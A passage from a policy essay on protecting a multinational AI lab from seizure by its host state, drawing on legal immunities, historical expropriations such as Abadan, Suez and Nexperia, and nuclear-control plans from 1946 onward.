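Inviolable premises are less useful if the host can keep people out of the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly, so the Assembly met in Geneva to hear him. A joint lab with 100,000 chips couldn't relocate like that. Its immunity might also exclude the contractors who did the work, unless the agreement named them.

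In the United States, a 1945 statute can give an organisation immunity from search and confiscation, but the president can withdraw that immunity by executive order, so founders would need a separate treaty. Congress could still override the treaty in American courts by passing a later law, although the United States would then be in breach of the treaty under international law.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks, has the most ambitious protection on record. In a 1930 convention with six other governments, Switzerland granted the bank a charter with the force of Swiss law and promised not to change it without their consent. The charter protects the bank's property and the deposits it holds from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation "in time of peace and in time of war". The other governments accepted the immunity too, so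 it also covers the bank's assets in their countries. This broader coverage would help a joint lab with data centers in several countries.

The bank kept operating throughout the Second World War. In May 1940 its managers, fearing a German invasion, moved it from Basel to the Swiss village of Château-d'Oex, and they returned that autumn. But the bank's immunity also helped Germany take Czechoslovak gold. In March 1939, after Germany had occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak central bank ordered under duress the transfer of about 23 tonnes of gold, held in London in the BIS's name, to Germany's account. The British government's lawyers advised that its promises to the BIS prevented it from intervening. Members of a joint lab should consider this case before they copy the charter, because the same immunity would stop a host from intervening even if someone had captured the lab's management.

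It is also unclear how much the BIS charter has been tested, because Switzerland had little reason to seize the bank's assets. Much of what the bank controlled was in other countries, and depositors would have withdrawn their money. The weights of a frontier model, by contrast, would be inside the host's borders and would work just as well after everyone had stopped trusting the host.

Data embassies extend the inviolability of premises to servers. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. It keeps copies of essential state records, such as the population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data center, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part or search its servers without consent. Estonia worries mainly about an attack on its own territory. Luxembourg has no obvious use for the Estonian land register, whereas a joint lab would ask for the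 same promise from a host that might badly want its data.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. The strongest arrangement it proposes would let a foreign government run a data center on Saudi soil under that government's own laws. The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was still a draft at the end of that year. Even if Saudi Arabia enacts the law, it could later repeal it, so a joint lab would be safer with a treaty that contained the same terms.

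### Promises not to nationalise

Bostrom would make nationalisation as difficult and costly as the law permits. His AGI company would use the protections multinational corporations already use against expropriation. He doesn't list them, but common ones include holding shares through a country with a good investment treaty, and contract clauses that freeze the rules for a fixed period. The host would also promise not to impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. He would like these pledges written into laws and treaties and repeated by the host's leaders. He reasons that well-established property rights may hold up better than rules invented for AGI.

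This seems right about ordinary politics. But a law against nationalisation lasts only until the legislature repeals it, since one Congress can't bind the next. A contract with the government is somewhat stronger. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its agreements with several savings banks, even though Congress had changed the rules. The banks could claim money but couldn't get the old rules back.

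A bigger problem is that a government can gain control of a lab without nationalising it. The Cairo Review expects the United States to start with compulsory reporting, then impose conditions on training and release, and then move to classified work and government direction of the lab's capacity. It expects formal nationalisation only if those steps fail, or in a crisis. A host could take nearly all of these steps without breaking a pledge not to nationalise. The members should therefore also ask for promises about specific acts, such as denying visas or reassigning chips.

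### A second state with authority

States other than the host may also be able to give the lab orders. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. If an American company operates a data center in Norway, Norway and the United States can both claim authority over it.

For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched 193 countries and compiled 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in all. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, compared with 11% of the value for companies from the project's own country and 5% for Chinese companies. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of the value was 56%.

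These figures are rough. The data use investment as a stand-in for computing power, end in the third quarter of 2024, and do not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Information about China is especially poor. But even if the American share is well below half, a joint lab that chose its site carefully and then hired a large American cloud company would give a second government a way to interfere with its compute. In June 2026, for example, an order that Washington sent to Anthropic by letter cut off users in every country.

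Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on the company's cooperation as well as on a legal claim. If the host and a foreign company's home government gave opposite orders, staff at the company's data center would have to decide which to disobey. The host could send police to the site, while the home government could only threaten the company.

### Getting the lab back

The host's own courts can usually issue an order fastest, and they are the only courts whose orders its officials are used to obeying. American courts, for example, can sometimes block a government action within days. But the host's courts are also the most likely to defer to it on national security.

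The International Court of Justice can order a state to return what it took, but only states can sue there, and only against a state that has accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Its old friendship treaties with Germany, the Netherlands and Japan still allow some disputes to go to the court, and a joint lab's treaty could do the same for all members. A final judgment takes years. The court can issue temporary orders much faster, but states can ignore them. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the United States applied to the court, which took less than three weeks to order Iran to hand the building back, but Iran never did so.

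If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the winner can go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China each have a veto. A joint lab hosted by one of those five countries could therefore expect no help from the Council. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment in favour of Nicaragua. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the International Court's judgments don't automatically bind American courts.

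Arbitration under an investment treaty commonly takes three to five years, and longer if the loser challenges the award, so the chips and the model would both be out of date by the time any money arrived. Under the ICSID Convention, the main convention on such arbitration, courts in member countries must enforce an award of money as if it were their own judgment, but they have no such duty to enforce an order to return a data center.

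A clear treaty can still be useful on the first day of a seizure. When a state breaks its obligations, international law allows the injured states to suspend some of their own obligations towards it until it complies. The other members could then lawfully stop delivering chips they had promised the host, without waiting for a court. This makes the penalty C more believable in the condition for seizure, p × S − C > J.

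None of these bodies can undo the copying of the weights. A court could order the host to return the building and delete the file, and the host could do both in front of inspectors while keeping another copy. The host's engineers would remember what they had learned and might already have used the model to train a successor. Since the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1928, the rule has been that a state that can't return what it took must pay what it was worth. At the 2026 costs that Abecassis and colleagues projected, a leading cluster and a leading training run would together come to about $6.8 billion, roughly a thousandth of annual US federal spending. A tribunal might add lost profits, but it would have no market price to use in valuing the advantage of being the only country with the model.

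## What happened when states seized multinational assets?

In four of these six disputes, the foreign owners eventually received money, after waits of two to twelve years. Only the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company regained a share in running what it had lost, after a coup made this possible. Across the six cases, hosts took hardware, shut partners out and ordered staff to keep working. None is a clear example of secret copying, though the most recent case includes an accusation of something close to it.

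### Iranian oil, 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, pumped Iran's oil and ran the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. A 1914 Act of Parliament had given the British government effective control of the company, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. Iran nationalised the company's Iranian assets in the spring of 1951. It accused the company of dividing the profits unfairly and discriminating against Iranian employees, according to Abdelrehim, Maltby and Toms's *Oil Nationalization and Managerial Response*.

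The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's 1933 concession gave it strong legal protection. It ran until 1993, barred Iran from cancelling it by legislation, and sent disputes to arbitration. After Iran nationalised the oil industry in 1951, Britain went to the International Court of Justice, which issued a temporary order in the company's favour that July. A year later the court ruled by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, because the concession was a contract with a company and not a treaty between states.

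The company's last British staff left in October 1951. Iran had hoped to hire foreign technicians until it could train its own, but the United States, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, Pakistan and West Germany all refused to supply them, and only Italy agreed, according to Wikiwand's *Abadan Crisis*. Iranian employees kept part of the industry going for the home market, but selling the oil abroad was harder. The company and six other large oil firms boycotted Iranian oil. According to Bamberg's *British Petroleum and Global Oil 1950–1975*, these firms held over 70% of the international industry's refining and marketing capacity. They also controlled many of the world's tankers. In July 1952 the Royal Navy forced an Italian tanker, the Rose Mary, into the port of Aden on the grounds that its cargo was stolen, which deterred most other tankers. Iran's output fell from 242 million barrels in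 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952.

The boycott was easier to sustain because buyers could get oil elsewhere. Middle Eastern oil production grew by around 10% a year in this period. According to company statements collected in The Mossadegh Project's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company*, the company told its shareholders by June 1952 that other sources had made up for the Iranian supplies.

Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, didn't give in despite the lost income. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services organised a coup that removed him. According to *Divvying Up the Loot* (Norouzi and Norouzi, 2019), a history sympathetic to Mosaddegh, Britain wanted the company to get everything back but soon accepted that it would have to share. Under the 1954 settlement, an international consortium ran the industry. The company and American firms each held 40% of the consortium, while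 Iran kept formal ownership of the industry and half the profits.

### The Suez Canal, 1956

President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. The company had its headquarters in Paris, the British government owned 44% of its shares, and its concession had twelve years left. An 1888 convention guaranteed free passage to ships of every nation, which protected the canal's users more than its owners. Nasser promised to respect the convention and to pay shareholders the last market price of their shares, which made it harder for Britain and France to argue that he had broken the law.

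The nationalisation law also ordered the company's employees to stay at their posts, with prison for those who left. Egypt later let them leave, and in mid-September most of the foreign pilots, who guided ships through the narrow channel, walked out with the company's encouragement. Only about 40 of the roughly 200 pilots were Egyptian. Britain and France expected traffic to stop, and they arranged for extra ships to arrive all at once to make sure it did. But the remaining pilots worked very long shifts, Egypt recruited others from countries such as Greece, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, and traffic continued at close to the usual rate. Britain and France had badly underestimated p, the chance in the condition for seizure that the host could make the asset work.

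Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt at the end of October. Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and the canal stayed closed until the following April. American financial pressure forced the British and French to withdraw. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders about 28 million Egyptian pounds, then worth some $81 million, and the company kept its assets outside Egypt.

### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

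Iran was the foreign investor in the dispute over Eurodif, a consortium that built a uranium enrichment plant in southern France. Enrichment raises the proportion of the type of uranium that fuels reactors. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed the consortium in 1973, and Iran took over Sweden's 10% share. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant in 1974 and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. In return, Iran could buy 10% of the output. Only France had access to the technology, and the plant operated solely under French law.

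Iran broke the agreement first. After the 1979 revolution, its new government stopped payments and announced that it was giving up nuclear power. Eurodif began arbitration and asked a Paris court to freeze about nine billion francs that the French side owed Iran in loan repayments. Iran claimed state immunity and won on appeal in 1982, but France's Court of Cassation upheld the freeze in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989) because Iran had lent the money for a commercial project.

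By 1991 the two governments were close to a settlement, and Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. Its foreign minister asked for enriched uranium at the last moment and France refused, according to French newspaper reports cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. Iran had no working nuclear power station, and France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. At the end of 1991 Iran accepted $1.6 billion for its loan and interest. It kept its indirect shareholding but never received any fuel.

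This is a weak example of a host acting in bad faith, since Iran had pulled out first and France had good reason to fear what Iran might do with uranium. But France made Iran's shares nearly useless without taking them or sending anyone to the plant. According to the Washington Institute's *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Iran has since used the episode to argue that it must enrich uranium at home, and its officials also blame the United States for pressuring France. A member shut out of a joint lab might similarly decide to build its own, which most joint projects are meant to prevent.

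### Gazprom's German subsidiary, 2022

Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state-controlled gas company Gazprom, owned a large gas trader and Germany's biggest gas storage site. At the end of March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom tried to transfer the subsidiary to an obscure new owner, which ordered it to liquidate. On 4 April the German government put the company under the trusteeship of the federal network regulator, which took over the shareholders' voting rights. Gazprom had ordinary property rights under German law, and a 1989 investment treaty between West Germany and the Soviet Union was still in force.

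The staff were mostly in Germany and stayed, so the regulator had no trouble running the offices. But in May Russia banned gas deliveries to the company, which then had to buy replacement gas at extremely high prices to honour its contracts. Germany lent it nearly €10 billion in June and more later. In November the government took full ownership, and the European Commission approved €6.3 billion in new capital on the condition that Germany sell most of the company by the end of 2028. The company, renamed SEFE, found other suppliers and returned to profit. Germany had kept its gas system running, but a smaller host might not have been able to afford it.

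### Foreign airliners in Russia, 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine, its airlines were flying more than 400 planes leased from foreign companies, many of them Irish. European sanctions gave the owners until 28 March 2022 to end the leases. Russia banned the export of the planes on 10 March, and four days later President Putin signed a law that let airlines register them in Russia and keep using them. Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty designed to help owners repossess aircraft, but the treaty did little for planes already in Russia. AerCap, the largest lessor, recovered 22 of its 135 planes.

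Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support. The Russian airlines bought parts through intermediaries in other countries and stripped some planes to repair others. They carried about 95 million passengers in 2022, down from 111 million in 2021, and by 2024 they were back to roughly the 2021 level. The embargo didn't ground the fleet, though it raised costs and may have reduced safety.

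The airlines also had to keep most of the planes away from countries where a court might impound them. This was one reason Russia later spent state money on settlements with the owners. AerCap, for example, received $645 million in 2023 for 17 planes flown by Aeroflot. Russia valued legal title because an airliner is more useful if it can safely land abroad. But a host could use a seized AI model without ever taking it out of the country.

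Most owners turned to their insurers, who argued over which kind of policy applied. In 2024 the High Court in London agreed to hear claims under the Russian airlines' policies, despite clauses that named Russian courts, because the owners were unlikely to get a fair trial in Russia. In June 2025 it ruled on the owners' own policies, finding that the export ban of 10 March 2022 had caused the losses and that the war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap alone won about $1 billion. The members of a joint lab could try to insure their chips in the same way, if they found insurers willing to take on that much risk at a single site.

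### Nexperia, 2025–2026

Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Before the dispute, Nexperia made wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, in Germany and Britain, and sent many of them to Asia to be cut and packaged. The head of its Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, southern China (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

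On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, against Nexperia, a company owned by China's Wingtech. He believed that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving technology, money and knowledge to a foreign entity, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order left Wingtech's ownership intact but, as Yicai Global reports, barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year. That day, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Wingtech. The Dutch government maintained that it had acted on its own, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia*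 (2025).

A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with a trustee, after members of Nexperia's board filed a complaint. Wingtech could cite its title to the shares and an investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, but it had lost control of Nexperia.

China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips from its Chinese plants. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz hurried to find other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing eased the ban after President Trump met President Xi in late October, and the Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. But the court's measures stayed in force, as Nexperia (2025) pointed out the same day. The export ban had put pressure on the Dutch government, which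 could suspend its own order, but the judges had no part in the deal.

By then the company had split. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to China in late October. It accused the Chinese unit of refusing to pay for them and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). A few months after the court ordered an investigation of the company in February, the Dongguan plant was running at 60–70% of its original capacity, a source told AFP, according to The Standard's *Nexperia's China unit nears fully local production of chips* (2026). In August the Chinese unit, which has an interest in sounding self-sufficient, announced that it had rebuilt a domestic supply chain after 330 days, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). The Dutch side has been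 adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, but each side has needed about a year to begin replacing the other.

The seizure has badly hurt Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. Its sales in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90%, according to Tom's Hardware, and its auditor couldn't verify 57% of its assets. Wingtech has sued in China, where a court froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029.

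On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for outside investors. Wingtech claims that these officials want it to keep the Chinese companies and give up control of the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or divide the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and insists that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia has sued Wingtech and its founder, Zhang, for damages that Wingtech puts at $2 billion, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for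 damages*.

### What decided the outcomes

| Case | What the host took or withheld | Protection on paper | Could the host run it alone? | Main costs | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian Oil, 1951 | Oil fields and refinery | Concession to 1993, with arbitration | Partly, but it couldn't export | About 96% of Iran's oil output by 1952 | Coup in 1953; consortium in 1954 |
| Suez Canal, 1956 | Canal and company offices in Egypt | Concession to 1968 | Yes | War; canal closed for months | Egypt kept the canal and paid shareholders |
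| Eurodif, from 1979 | Iran's loan repayments, later its fuel | Shares and a supply contract | Yes, France already ran it | Twelve years of dispute | Money for Iran, no fuel |
| Gazprom Germania, 2022 | Votes, then ownership | German property law, investment treaty | Yes, with new gas suppliers | Billions of euros in state support | Germany owns it and must sell most of it |
| Leased airliners, 2022 | Several hundred planes | Leases, Cape Town Convention | Yes, with smuggled parts | Fewer flights at first; billions for insurers | Russia kept most; insurers and Russia paid |
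| Nexperia, 2025 | The owner's control | Share title, investment treaty | Only in part | Stopped car production; a divided company | Unresolved in December 2026 |

Formal protections did not keep the asset in the owner's hands in any of these cases, but they did affect who received money and how much. The Suez shareholders and the aircraft lessors did fairly well, while Gazprom has lost its company and Wingtech is still in court.

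Foreign skills mattered less than the owners expected. Egypt replaced its foreign canal pilots within weeks, and Russia kept complicated aircraft flying for years. Even in Iran, the shortage of technicians did less damage than the shortage of buyers for its oil. Egypt didn't lack customers, because ships avoiding the canal had to sail around Africa.

Retaliation worked fastest when it cut off something the host needed every week. European carmakers held small stocks of Nexperia's chips, so China's ban hurt them within a month. The parts embargo on Russia worked slowly because planes can go a long time between major repairs. The boycott of Iran caused enormous losses but didn't make Mosaddegh hand back the oil industry.

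In the three recent cases, the host acted when it thought it was about to lose something. Gazprom was abandoning its German subsidiary, the lessors were about to recall their planes, and the Dutch government feared that Nexperia's technology was leaving for China. The members of a joint lab should consider this when they plan for a crisis, because if they began to fly their researchers home or move the weights abroad, the host might seize the lab to stop them, even if it had not planned to before.

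### How often states expropriate

Case studies exaggerate the danger because they rarely cover firms whose hosts left them alone. Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs*, counted 511 acts between 1960 and 1976 in which developing countries forced foreign investors to give up their property. He included forced sales and renegotiated contracts as well as formal expropriation. These acts affected 1,535 firms in 76 countries, at most about 5% of the foreign-owned firms there, or around 0.3% a year. The number of acts peaked in the mid-1970s and fell to almost nothing in the 1980s. A smaller wave followed in the 2000s, mainly in oil, gas and mining, with Venezuela and Bolivia prominent.

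Industries varied widely around this average. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) covers oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. It finds that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions put few limits on leaders. The price effect fits the condition for seizure, since a high price raises S, the value of exclusive control. A joint lab's models could rise in value much faster than oil ever has.

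The second finding is weak evidence that a lab would be safe in a rich democracy with independent courts. Kobrin's data leave out rich countries, and Germany and the Netherlands both intervened recently under laws meant for emergencies. A dataset may not count a trusteeship or a court-appointed director as expropriation. The low average rate therefore shows that hosts usually leave ordinary foreign businesses alone, but we can infer very little from it about a strategic asset in a crisis.

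### Bodies that hosts have left alone

CERN has worked on Swiss soil since 1954, and neither Switzerland nor France, its second host, has ever tried to seize it. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, belongs to the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and France hasn't tried to seize it either. Both organisations have treaties that protect their premises, but the treaties may not be the reason the hosts have left them alone.

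A host would gain hardly anything by seizing CERN. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so Switzerland can already read them. The largest accelerator runs under both Switzerland and France, and a government in a crisis would have no urgent use for it. ITER is still under construction and doesn't plan to begin research until 2034. Its members make most of their contributions at home and deliver them as finished components. If France seized the site, it would have an unfinished reactor and still need the other members to deliver the remaining parts.

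ITER has at least been through some political strain. Russia remained a member and kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine, even though France, ITER's host, was sanctioning Russia and arming Ukraine. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, but its member states decided this together, and the hosts did not impose it. In both cases the hosts followed the agreed rules, but they had little to lose by doing so at the time.

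Immunity has failed to protect premises that a government was determined to enter. In December 2025, Israeli police entered the East Jerusalem compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in a dispute over what the city called unpaid taxes. The 1946 convention makes UN premises inviolable, and the UN protested, but it could not keep the police out. The treaties may have helped CERN and ITER in small ways, by settling disputes over tax or visas before they grew. There is no good evidence that they would stop a host government from seizing a lab it wanted.

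### An oil field, a canal or a chip firm?

Like an oil field, a data center is vulnerable mainly because its capital is sunk, which is the basis of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Iran's plan failed because it had to ship its oil past the Royal Navy to buyers who belonged to a boycott, but a host that seized an AI model would not have to ship anything. It could use the model in its own ministries and army without making a sale, or send the output abroad by cable.

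The Suez Canal kept running after its experts left, even though guiding ships through it had looked like a rare skill. Running a finished AI model is probably much easier than training its successor, and a host with a few competent engineers might have the model running within days. Losing the researchers would matter more if the host wanted to train the next generation of models. The lab's location, unlike the canal's, wouldn't be unique, and the other members could build another data center elsewhere if they could get the chips.

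Nexperia is in the same industry as the lab's suppliers, but the airliners are a better match for a data center's ability to run without new supplies. A chip firm stops work when wafers stop arriving, while a data center doesn't need new chips every week. The airliners were also expensive machines from a few foreign manufacturers, and they kept working for years after the manufacturers withdrew support. The main difference is that no lessor could ground a plane from abroad, whereas the lab's members might have kill switches.

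None of these assets could be copied the way a model's weights can. When Iran took the refinery, the company knew exactly what it had lost and could recover part of it in the 1954 settlement. The nearest parallel to copied weights is the know-how at Nexperia, where both halves of the company kept their engineers and continued making chips.

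## How did nuclear planners deal with the same danger?

The owners in those six disputes mostly relied on contracts and treaties, and improvised once the host had acted. American nuclear planners gave the problem more thought. In early 1946 they had to decide where an international agency should put plants that could make material for atomic bombs, knowing that any host could seize them. They didn't expect to stop a determined host, so they wanted to limit what it would gain from a seizure and delay that gain long enough for other countries to respond.

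No state has seized an internationally owned nuclear plant, so the evidence consists of plans, a few facilities that host countries have left alone, and two cases in which one state's weapons were based in another.

### Similar plants in several countries

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control the world's uranium and own the plants that turn uranium into bomb material, along with the stockpiles. Countries could run safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The report is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who headed the State Department committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the committee's five consultants.

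The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants against the host country. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on spreading the plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind. They called this a "strategic balance" and expected to write the locations into the Authority's charter. They conceded that keeping stockpiles balanced between nations would not be simple.

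Three other measures would support the balance. Engineers would design the plants to pose as little danger as possible. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as made economic sense. It would also dilute or "denature" the material where it could, so that nobody could put it straight into a bomb. The consultants estimated that a host would then need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the other countries could spend the year preparing their defences.

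In return for accepting a plant, a host could get electricity or steam from the Authority, since plants that made bomb material also produced a great deal of energy. The charter would try to keep the price fair. The host could also choose the plant's site within its borders, although the decision to put a plant in that country would be strategic.

These measures fit the condition for seizure, p × S − C > J, quite well. The balance lowers S, because a host that seizes its own plants doesn't get exclusive control of anything. Denatured material lowers p for the first year or so, the clear warning makes C more likely, and the supply of power adds to J.

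But a balance protects only the countries that have plants, and other countries would have to rely on those that do. It also does nothing to keep the peace after a seizure. If one host took its plants, the others would presumably take theirs, and the world would have several new nuclear powers within a couple of years. The consultants were planning for the collapse of the Authority and wanted the major powers to start from equal positions if it did collapse.

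### The years before the balance

In 1946 there was no balance to preserve, because the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that other countries could rely for their security only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

Moving to a balance would take years. The Authority would begin by taking control of raw materials around the world, and would take over the American plants on a schedule that governments still had to negotiate. Until similar plants existed elsewhere, the American ones would stay where they were. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down in the meantime. Acheson's committee had insisted that the report discuss these stages. One member, Vannevar Bush, worried that America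 had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union still had a huge army. The consultants were reluctant because they feared the section would imply distrust of other countries.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted to punish violators without letting any country veto the punishment. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the plan was in operation (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out a control system.

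That October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no chance of adoption, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

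The Soviet government repeatedly raised the problem of the transition. *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) told Soviet delegates that national quotas for atomic production made no sense until states had banned the bomb. It also predicted that any control body would become a tool of the Americans and British while they still had bombs. The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) summarises talks held a year later, in which the Soviet delegate Yakov Malik complained that the agency would start by controlling uranium in places such as the Belgian Congo, while America's plants remained free of control indefinitely. The American delegate, John Hickerson, denied that the plan fixed this order and pointed out that a UN commission would decide by majority when each stage was complete. The Soviet government usually lost such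 votes, so this is unlikely to have reassured it.

Malik's objection was fair, but it probably wasn't why the plan failed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the consultants met, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Better terms for the transition might have made no difference.

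A joint AI lab could easily repeat the problem. The quickest way to start would be to use existing compute and build sites in other member states later, but Abecassis and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of existing compute is American. Until those sites were built, the other members would have to trust the United States without having a comparable site of their own. Some of them might prefer to wait until a second site was ready before training the most capable models, but waiting would slow the lab down.

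### Material that is slow to use

The consultants' year of warning depended partly on denaturing, which would mean mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a host could not separate them by ordinary chemistry and would need a large separation plant like the ones at Oak Ridge.

Newspaper readers got the impression that denaturing made the material safe, so General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together a group of its leading scientists. The State Department (1946) published their statement on 9 April. The scientists thought a country without a separation plant would need one to three years to build one and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country with a plant ready to run would need only months. In some cases denatured material could still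 make a bomb, though a much weaker one. They expected denaturing to help but warned against relying on it alone.

Even this was too hopeful, because nobody found a denaturant for plutonium that worked as the consultants had wanted, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which weapon designers had good reason to avoid. The scientists' point that the delay depends on what else the host owns has held up better. For an AI model, the equivalent of the separation plant is whatever the host would still need to run the file.

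Seven years later, Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, returned to the risk of seizure in *Atomic Control Plan* (1953). President Eisenhower had just proposed, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, that countries give some of their nuclear material to an international pool. Bowie distinguished the risk that a state might build secret plants, which inspectors would have to find, from the risk that it might seize a known plant on its own territory. The risk of seizure lasted as long as the plant was running there, and the surest remedy was to stop production.

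For existing stockpiles, Bowie suggested combining three measures. An international agency would take control of nearly all the material, though it could never be sure that states had not hidden some. The agency would convert the material into a form that needed long processing in unusual facilities before it could be used in a weapon. It would also store the material in a remote place that would be hard to reach for any state likely to want it. Other countries could then step in before the material became a serious threat.

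He also noticed that the danger depended on the size of the pool. If countries gave up only a small part of their material, each would still have its own stockpile to use against anyone who seized the common one. If they gave up most of it, the security of the pool would matter far more. The same applies to joint AI labs. Members of Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC would have no frontier labs of their own to fall back on. Keeping national labs would give members less to fear from a seizure, but also less reason to join.

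### What governments built

Nobody built the Atomic Development Authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, mostly inspects plants that others own. By then, as Summerscales notes, prospectors had found far more uranium than the planners of 1946 expected, and nobody could feasibly own all the mines. A few smaller institutions did put parts of the plans into practice.

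Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, comes closest to a strategic balance. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. It has plants at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England and Gronau in Germany, and since 2010 a fourth in New Mexico. A committee of the three founding governments supervises the technology and decides unanimously. If the Dutch government seized the Almelo plant, Britain and Germany could still enrich uranium, whereas the partners in Eurodif depended on a single plant in France.

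None of Urenco's hosts has tried to seize a plant, but this is weak evidence that the balance works. The three founders are close allies, Britain has had its own nuclear weapons throughout, and the other two have shown no sign of wanting a bomb since they joined. The plants also enrich uranium to only around 5%, while a weapon normally needs about 90%. But most of the work of enrichment goes into the first few per cent, so a host that could rearrange the centrifuges might close the gap in months or less. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed the same interval by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb.

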